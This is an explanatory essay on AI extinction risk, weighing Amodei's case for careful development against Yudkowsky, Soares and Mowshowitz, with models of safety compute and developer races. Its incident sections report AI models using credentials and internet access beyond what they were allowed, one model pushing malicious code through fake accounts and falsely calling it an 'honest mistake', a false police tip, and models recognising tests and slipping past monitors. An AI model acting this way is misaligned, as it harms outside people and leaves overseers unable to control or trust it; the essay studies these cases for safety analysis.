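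Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. It might fail in different ways from other safety methods, and they suggest it could also check the actions of other AI systems. Dung and Mai caution that researchers don't yet know whether it can be combined with current training methods.

### How much could early safety research help?

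Better safeguards require research, which competes with other work for computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and making its AI safer. The model covers the AI Futures Project's 18-month period, which ends when AI outperforms top experts.

The danger in Gan's model has two sources. Running a model is risky because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Stepping up to a more capable model adds a separate risk, which depends on the size of the step and not on how long it takes. Safety knowledge, S, lowers both:

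monthly hazard = (risk of running the model + risk per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Each increase of about 0.7 in S halves the hazard. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Slower progress therefore adds some risk, because the company spends more months running each model. The total risk from moving to more capable models stays the same unless safety knowledge improves. If the company learned nothing from safety research, shifting computing power from capability research to safety research would make a catastrophe slightly more likely.

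At full speed, the company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising the safety share to about 15% throughout, by taking computing power from customers, lowers the risk to 58%. A better plan, which starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research and returns to 5% halfway to the final level of capability, lowers it to 51%. Under either plan, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

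Starting early helps because what researchers learn in the first months makes every later model safer. It is also cheaper, since customers lose less while the company's models are weaker and it has less computing power. Gan repeated the calculation with lower starting risks:

| Risk at full speed | Risk with early safety research |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 51% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 2.6% |

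The plan removes about half of the total hazard in every row. For small risks, this nearly halves the probability of a catastrophe. In the 75% case, the remaining hazard still makes a catastrophe slightly more likely than not.

These results come from a scenario rather than from measurements. Gan took both the 75% figure and the 40% risk under strict regulation from the AI Futures Project. He treated the difference as the effect of a 12-month pause, which implies that safety research at its usual 5% share halves the hazard about every eight months. As Gan acknowledges in his paper on risk ceilings, nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The model's results about when to do the research therefore depend on the assumption that it works.

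Gan's main results also assume that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because an AI that is still under control could help align its successors. When he dropped this assumption in a version of the 75% scenario, a plan that cost customers the same amount left the risk at 99%, so a temporary effort is not enough if the danger continues.

Amodei (2026) thinks safety research now achieves more than it used to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he compares trying to solve alignment in 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before AI becomes critically powerful, could greatly reduce the risk.

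Anthropic has chosen a much shorter delay for itself. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. At the rate Gan assumes, two weeks of ordinary safety research would lower the later hazard by only about 4%. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but even that would lower the hazard by only 16% to 22% at the same rate. Anthropic's wait may also delay progress by less than 14 days, because the company can keep using its previous model.

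In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. His comparison assumes that the driver learns nothing about the road while moving slowly, but Amodei's case for slowing down depends on what researchers learn in the extra time.

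### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think care is not enough

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker systems will still hold for superintelligence. Soares argues that a small improvement in the quality of a system's thinking can enormously increase what it can do. Working out 90% of how to build a microscopic machine does not produce a machine that does 90% of the job. He says he could do things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. AI might therefore go from fairly harmless to able to kill everyone without first causing serious but survivable failures.

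They also worry that good behavior may not last as a system becomes more capable. Developers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off, but a capable system with strong aims has a reason to resist this. In a passage that a reader quotes below Soares's comments, Yudkowsky predicts that corrigibility taught in safe conditions is unlikely to carry over to more intelligent systems in dangerous conditions. He expects such a system to use its planning abilities to get around its earlier training, for instance by manipulating people without their noticing.

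Soares thinks making a system deeply deferential to people would require a mastery of its inner workings that researchers are nowhere near achieving. He also doubts they could avoid the problem by combining many weak, obedient systems into a powerful one, because he expects the combination would either not be very capable or not stay obedient.

He doesn't expect warnings to help much either. He points out that Covid was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. AI has far more money behind it. If a careful company recognized the danger and stopped, a less careful one could go ahead.

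Carlsmith answered many of these points in his replies to Soares:

- Technologies often improve gradually. The first airplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time before they could cross the Atlantic.
- Developers do not have to release AI to the whole world at the press of a button. They can try it in limited settings, learn what goes wrong and take away its access.
- Societies do sometimes react strongly to accidents. The disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller than Covid, and such accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, Carlsmith would expect research bans and intense international cooperation.

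Soares agreed that a disaster on that scale might change people's minds, but thought one was unlikely, because an AI able to kill 50 million people could probably kill everyone.

The Hugging Face incident shows that people can get a warning from AI with very little harm done. Amodei calls it one of two developments that convinced him to slow down. Soares's prediction was about much larger disasters and whether the response would be adequate, so the incident does not refute it. A 14-day wait is only weak evidence that he was wrong about the response.

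Yudkowsky and Soares have identified a serious way careful development could fail, but their argument does not justify near-certainty, because it depends on how future systems will behave after training with methods that are still being developed. A reader of the exchange made a similar objection and could not see how anyone could be more than 95% confident in Yudkowsky's claims. Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks very small is uncertain for the same reason.

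### Do good operations amount to alignment?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts more of Amodei's view than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but still thinks it falls well short. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", the idea that the risk becomes acceptable if everyone does their job well and takes moderate care. He agrees that careless developers could make the danger much worse, and that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects.

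Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that this will also be enough for superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for that purpose. If he is right, a race to the top would lead other companies to copy practices that do not work, while Anthropic's efforts to stay in the lead would encourage them to move faster.

Careful operation would prevent many accidents, such as an engineer turning off a monitor or releasing the wrong version of a model, but it would not provide a solution to alignment if researchers have not found one. AI companies do not have past disasters to learn from, as airlines do, so a company could carry out every planned test perfectly and still miss a dangerous system if the tests cannot detect the problem.

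Mowshowitz also says that Amodei has to believe in operational excellence because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. That is a reason to examine Amodei's claim closely, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

### What would have to be true?

For Amodei to be right, most dangerous faults would have to appear while people could still correct them, and solutions found on weaker models would have to keep working on stronger ones. Safety research would have to keep up with capabilities. Even the least careful developer able to build the stronger models would have to take enough care, or others would have to be able to contain what it built.

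Yudkowsky and Soares would be right if the first system able to defeat humanity arrived before anyone knew how to make it reliably accept correction. This could happen because abilities jump suddenly, because good behavior breaks down at higher intelligence, or because competition leaves too little time. More time could still help, and Soares said his odds would be much better if human-level AI arrived after 2070.

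Mowshowitz would be right if alignment needed even one discovery that better procedures could not replace. Researchers might still make that discovery, but a company could not count on having it by its planned release date.

Evidence from new models can help settle this. Amodei's view becomes more plausible if safety methods work the first time developers use them on a more capable model, or if inspection reveals hidden problems before they cause harm. It becomes less plausible if developers have to repair their methods after each advance, especially if the failures become harder to detect. But even a long series of successes would leave some doubt about the first system that could prevent people from correcting it.

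Someone who is unsure who is right can include both possibilities in her estimate. Suppose she gives a 2% chance that someone builds superintelligence and that it kills everyone however carefully developers work. Otherwise, she thinks the risk is 3%, and that care could lower it to 1%. Her total without care is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4.9%

With care, it is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 3.0%

Careful development removes about two-fifths of the risk, close to the half that Jones assumed spending could remove. About two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and that part would go away only if nobody built superintelligence.

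## How well has careful practice worked so far?

Careful developers have measurably changed how their models behave, but nobody can yet show that they have lowered the chance of a catastrophe. Today's models are probably not capable of causing one, so the absence of one is little evidence that the safeguards work. In 2026, models from companies known for caution took harmful actions against real people and organizations, and in some cases nobody noticed for months.

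### Better behavior in tests

Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a model can work without affecting anything outside. For one test in 2026, the company weakened the sandbox so that a model could reach files and login details it was not supposed to use. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, used them in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The newer model is very good at finding security flaws, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop.

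The comparison makes Mythos 5.2 look better because Mythos 5 was an unusually bad starting point. Another recent Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, had already scored 3.3% on the same test, about the same as Mythos 5.2.

A 3.1% rate is also high for a system that works on many tasks. Over 100 independent situations of this kind, a model would have about a 96% chance of breaking the rules at least once.

The sandbox was deliberately weak, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Anthropic monitored the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, and found it working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. Anthropic found that in those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. That is reassuring, but at that rate a company that checked 10 million responses a day could still find up to 1,000 cases daily.

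### Removing dangerous material from training

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to make it less useful to criminals. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

A developer can weaken a specific dangerous skill by choosing the model's training data. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%. Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over that, and filtering reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

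Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further, perhaps on the material that Moonshot left out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the same kind of filtering in downloadable models of proteins and found that it was effective, but that further training might undo it. Moonshot's precaution is therefore more likely to stop someone who uses the model as released than a skilled group willing to modify it.

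### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026 AISI measured how well seven models could hack. Each had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and AISI ran the exercise 122 times. To see the models' full abilities, the testers gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous actions.

In 10 of the runs, the models took 19 actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to fix it and then tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts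 to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

The unauthorized activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and shut everything down within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

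The testers had removed two of the usual safeguards, so the incident is mainly evidence of how well safety training works on its own, and much weaker evidence of how often the public version of a model would do this. A person caught the malicious code, and AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

Faulty instructions explain some of the behavior but not all of it. In some runs, AISI mistakenly told the models to stay away from the part of the network they needed to solve the task. But models also attacked outsiders in runs where the instructions were correct.

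AISI researchers later replayed the worst case in a simulation with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They included up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will follow a rule just because it can explain the rule correctly.

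Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The exception was Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the group. Anthropic suggests that better safety training may have contributed to the improvement in its newer models, while AISI thinks some of it may have come from the models knowing they were being tested. Models increasingly recognize tests and are becoming harder to monitor, which weakens good results as evidence, including the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

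Not all developers have improved. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's previous models did.

AISI has changed its practice since the incident. Its testers now have to justify giving a model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that such access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI is also introducing monitors that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that every task has a permitted solution.

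### Incidents that Anthropic found late

Anthropic had similar problems in tests built by an outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error left it online, and it gained unauthorized access to real systems.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of past tests and disclosed three such incidents on July 30, 2026. The search missed a fourth, which dated from January. Staff found it about seven months later, in August, partly because they were collecting records for METR, an outside organization, to review. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

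On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam but later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

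Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. It has also built an automated monitor that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the monitor detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This addresses the delay, since a search of old records can only find actions that have already happened.

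A gap in one of Anthropic's automated misuse filters also went unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When the company disclosed the gap, it raised its rating of the risk that people would use its models to make known types of chemical or biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and some are public only because the company and AISI chose to publish them. Less open developers may have had as many. But the delays matter for any plan that depends on catching problems early. A false tip can go unnoticed for two months without doing much harm, but a model copying itself or helping someone make a virus could do far more in that time.

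### METR's review of the "low risk" rating

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they have concealed from testers, and very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. If they did have such a misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

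On October 20, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

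They had read the company's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. AISI's investigation supports that concern, since Järviniemi and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis implying that one of the company's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in an earlier incident.

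Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The narrow scope weakens METR's agreement more than its criticism, because reviewers can find flaws in an argument by reading it but need much more information to confirm that a model is safe.

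To see why the reason for a low rating matters, split the risk into three factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(a model attempts it) × P(it is able to) × P(safeguards fail to stop it)

If the second factor is tiny, the risk is tiny however large the other two are. In an example with invented numbers, a careful developer's model has a 5% chance of attempting a catastrophe and safeguards that would fail half the time. A careless developer's model has a 50% chance of attempting one and no safeguards.

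| Chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe | Risk from the careful developer | Risk from the careless developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.0025% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 1.25% | 25% |

In the first row, both developers would almost certainly have a clean record, so their records alone would not show that one is 20 times as dangerous as the other. The difference would become obvious only with more capable models, when it might be too late. Claiming that care has already lowered the risk of catastrophe therefore requires direct evidence about the first and third factors, and METR found that evidence inadequate. Anthropic's precautions may be working well, but the low rating would be much the same if they were not.

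The argument from limited capability also gets weaker with every new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, again partly because of those models' limited capabilities. Models have become far more capable since then. Anthropic's own report lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

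One early sign would be AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic has a warning threshold for this, and in a second review, published on November 5, METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from those models to be low.

Anthropic now lets outside reviewers see more. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. METR also saw extensive private data for a related assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's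 reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible worry for a company that wants to slow the race, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgment.

### What aviation did with its accidents

Airlines are the usual example of an industry that made a dangerous technology safe through careful practice. *Airline safety* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, reports that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, the figure was one in 13.7 million, so flying became about 39 times as safe in half a century.

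No single invention explains this. Engines and airframes became more reliable, crews trained in simulators, and regulators required equipment that warns pilots about high ground and other aircraft. Independent investigators studied each serious accident and published what they found, so that every airline could learn from one airline's crash. Many of the most important changes followed particular disasters:

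| Accident | Deaths | What changed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An airliner hits a mountain in Virginia, 1974 | 92 | Ground-proximity warnings become mandatory on US airliners, and pilots get a confidential way to report mistakes |
| Two jumbo jets collide on a runway in Tenerife, 1977 | 583 | Clearer radio phrases, and training that encourages junior crew to challenge the captain |
| An airliner and a small plane collide over California, 1986 | 82 | US airliners have to carry automatic collision-avoidance equipment |
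| Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crash, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Regulators ground the model, and Boeing redesigns its flight-control software |

These accidents alone killed more than 1,100 people. Investigators could learn from each accident, which would be impossible after human extinction.

Aviation also learns from events in which nobody dies. In the late 1990s, US regulators, airlines and manufacturers formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied accident records and later used data from routine flights to find dangers before crashes happened. The Federal Aviation Administration says that this work, together with newer aircraft and rules, lowered the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. AI developers can also learn from near misses. The attack on the software project and the false police tip resemble near misses, and AISI and Anthropic responded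 roughly as an airline should, by publishing the details and changing their procedures.

Aviation's near misses are easier to interpret than AI's. Investigators know from past crashes which small failures tend to lead to disaster, and airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so they can soon see whether a change has helped. AI developers cannot yet tell whether a model that uses someone else's login details is an early version of something deadly or just a nuisance. They can count how often it happens and make it rarer, as Anthropic did, but they don't know how much this lowers the risk of extinction.

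The 737 MAX shows that even a mature safety system can fail when engineers introduce something new. Regulators had approved the aircraft under rules that drew on decades of accidents. After the first crash killed 189 people, most regulators let the plane keep flying while investigators looked for the cause. They grounded it only after a second crash, less than five months later.

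## Is the risk neglected, and why?

By the end of 2026, the risk of extinction from AI no longer lacked attention, but probably too few people and too little money were devoted to reducing it. By one count, about 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025. Funding for this work from outside the AI companies was almost certainly below 1% of what the largest technology companies spent on data centers. Both figures are rough.

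People neglect a risk when they put less effort into reducing it than the stakes justify. Low spending can be reasonable if a risk is tiny or impossible to reduce. A risk can also be neglected despite daily news coverage, if few researchers, little money and little computing power go toward reducing it.

### Researchers and money

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year and about 500 on related subjects such as governance. His estimate for 2022 was about 400 in total. He added up the staff working on AI safety at organizations that do so explicitly, often guessing the number at each one. A broader definition of safety research could easily double the count.

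For comparison, AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 AI researchers to its 2023 survey, or about 33 for every technical safety researcher in McAleese's estimate. The two groups overlap, and most of the 20,000 were not building the most capable models, so the ratio is only a rough measure of the imbalance.

Safety research is also growing in China. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two months are weak evidence of a trend, and nobody has published good figures on funding for independent Chinese researchers.

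The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. In early 2025 it planned to give about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. It has since given $36 million to one group, Redwood Research, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The United Kingdom has one of the largest government programs. Its AI Security Institute had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025.

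These figures cover different periods and kinds of work, so they don't add up to a reliable total. A generous guess for all safety funding from outside the companies is $500 million a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent around $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, about 800 times that guess. Most of that went to data centers, and much of their computing power serves ordinary customers, so not all of the $400 billion counts as spending on more dangerous AI.

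Developers don't publish the most important figure, which is how much of their computing power goes to safety research. The 5% share in Gan's models is an assumption. If a company spent $20 billion a year on computing and used 5% of it for safety, it would be spending $1 billion on safety, twice the guess for all outside funding.

Companies' promises about safety research are a poor substitute for published figures on the resources it gets. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that. According to Gan, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. That includes capability research,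 safety research and internal use, so it doesn't show how much went to safety.

### Is this too little?

At $10 million per life, another $500 million a year of safety funding would be worth its cost to the United States alone if each year's spending saved 50 American lives in expectation. If the risk of extinction is 0.1%, each year's spending would have to eliminate 1/6,800 of that risk. If the risk is only 0.001%, it would have to eliminate 1/68.

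The first of these seems a low bar for doubling a field's outside funding, so anyone who puts the risk at 0.1% or more should probably consider it neglected. Someone could still reasonably disagree because they think safety research achieves nothing or mainly helps companies build more capable products. The field may also be short of experienced researchers, which extra money cannot quickly fix.

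### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused the company and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that their safety work is inadequate for the pressure it is under, not that it is fake. He wrote that researchers can see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

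Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his colleague Samuel Marks as saying that more senior employees are generally more worried.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, far more than earlier posts with similar warnings. Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with much the same message, and Mrinank Sharma's drew about a million when he resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also contrasts the political responses. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary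 as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference. By September most Americans already opposed new data centers near their homes, largely because of electricity bills, so they were receptive to a warning about AI companies. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more believable each time people hear it, even without new evidence. Cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the number of views is no reason to believe Coxon more than Leike. Hubinger's support is better evidence because he knows the research.

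Some of the response was hostile. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation.

### Did effort follow attention?

Some effort followed, mostly in politics. On September 29, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and loss of control.

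Supporters of AI safety also became major donors in the congressional elections, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Their main opponent, the industry-backed group Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Campaign money may lead to better laws, but it doesn't pay for research.

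Nobody can say how much of this Coxon caused, because the Hugging Face incident came first, as did a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing development. Head counts and budgets also take longer than three months to change. For now, the evidence that 2026 ended the neglect of safety *research* is weak.

Much more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $400 million a year. Stan notes that the projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

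This source of money has two drawbacks. Chen suspects that the main safety funders already have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash in AI shares could cut many grants at once. A commenter on Chen's questions replied that the money might matter less after a crash, presumably because progress would have slowed. That would help only if development slowed along with share prices. The other drawback is a loss of independence. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and outside investigators will be less independent if their funding rises and falls with the value of the companies they investigate.

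### Why nobody has enough reason to pay

Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, argues that this kind of risk is neglected because whoever pays to reduce it gets only a small part of the benefit. He made the argument in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction*, published by the Australian Treasury.

Future people would gain most from humanity's survival, but they cannot vote, buy insurance, sue or pay anyone to protect them. Standard economic methods also give them very little weight. Discounting future lives at 5% a year, as economists often discount money, would make one life today count for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. This explanation matters only to people who think future generations should count.

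Survival is also what economists call a global public good, which leads to the problem Chevalier raised, that countries may leave the spending to others. Imagine a $20 billion safety program that would save 10,000 lives in expectation, spread evenly over the world's population. At $10 million per life, the program is worth $100 billion to humanity, but much less to any one country:

| Who benefits | Share of world population | Expected lives saved | Value |
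| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 100% | 10,000 | $100 billion |
| India | 18% | 1,800 | $18 billion |
| United States | 4.25% | 425 | $4.25 billion |
| Australia | 0.34% | 34 | $0.34 billion |

No country would pay for the program alone, even though it is worth five times its cost.

Leigh's next reason is that companies have too little incentive to invest in safeguards against catastrophe. A more capable model brings its developer profits, while such a safeguard also protects rivals and people who never buy from the company. Companies already have a reason to prevent faults that would annoy customers, so the shortfall in investment should be largest for safeguards that mostly protect outsiders, such as research on controlling systems that don't exist yet.

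Politicians also have weak incentives to prevent disasters. Voters can't see a disaster that was prevented, so a minister gets more credit for responding to a crisis than for preventing one. Leigh thinks uncertainty makes this worse, because officials may underestimate risks that have no record of past cases.

The public-good argument explains neglect of the risk less well in the United States than in Australia. Some safety measures look worthwhile for Americans even if nobody else benefits, but the US government spends little on them. Leigh also cites Jones's spending figures, though his argument about incentives doesn't depend on them. For large countries, politics and uncertainty probably matter more than the temptation to let others pay.

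### A race between two developers

Competition gives developers another reason to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how in a simple model.

Each developer has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The developer with the highest score builds advanced AI first. That developer then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

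In an example with µ = 1, two developers are racing, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's. Each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it cares only about its own chance of winning without a disaster. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. If one cuts its safety to 90%, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its chance of winning safely becomes 0.595 × 0.9, or 53.6%. The cut improves that developer's chance of winning safely, so its rival has a reason to cut its safety too.

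| Safety level of both developers | Each one's chance of winning safely | Its chance if it alone cuts safety by 10 points | Is the cut worthwhile? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | 53.6% | Yes |
| 80% | 40% | 41.7% | Yes |
| 50% | 25% | 23.8% | No |

The developers stop cutting safety when the chance of disaster reaches 50%. By then, each one's chance of success has fallen from 50% to 25%. Both would have done better by staying at complete safety, but a developer that did so while the other cut corners would have hurt its own chances.

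The general result follows from comparing the gain and the loss from a very small cut, ε. With n developers, the cut raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, where e measures how much it minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the developer would have won anyway. Cutting stops when the two are equal:

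(ε ÷ µ) × s × e = ε ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, everyone chooses complete safety. With five developers instead of two, safety falls to 20% and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. If the developers care only half as much about losing (e = 0.5), the risk falls to 60% with five developers and to zero with two.

Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, though some safety work does not. Still, it shows that developers may take too few precautions even when they all understand the danger.

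### What the newer models add

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to harm it more than help it.

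An example with invented numbers shows why this can be rational. A company values winning at 10, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −100. If it stays out, a rival will build AGI with a 10% risk of catastrophe, so the company expects:

0.10 × (−100) = −10

If it joins, it has an even chance of winning, but the competition raises the risk to 12%:

0.12 × (−100) + 0.88 × 0.5 × 10 = −7.6

So the company joins, although it would rather nobody built AGI, an outcome it values at 0. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a company whether it took part or not, so it "may as well participate". This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while building it as fast as they can.

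Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A company can keep pace with it and create no risk, or move ahead of it and expose both companies to a disaster that would end their profits. Each company can see what the other does and respond.

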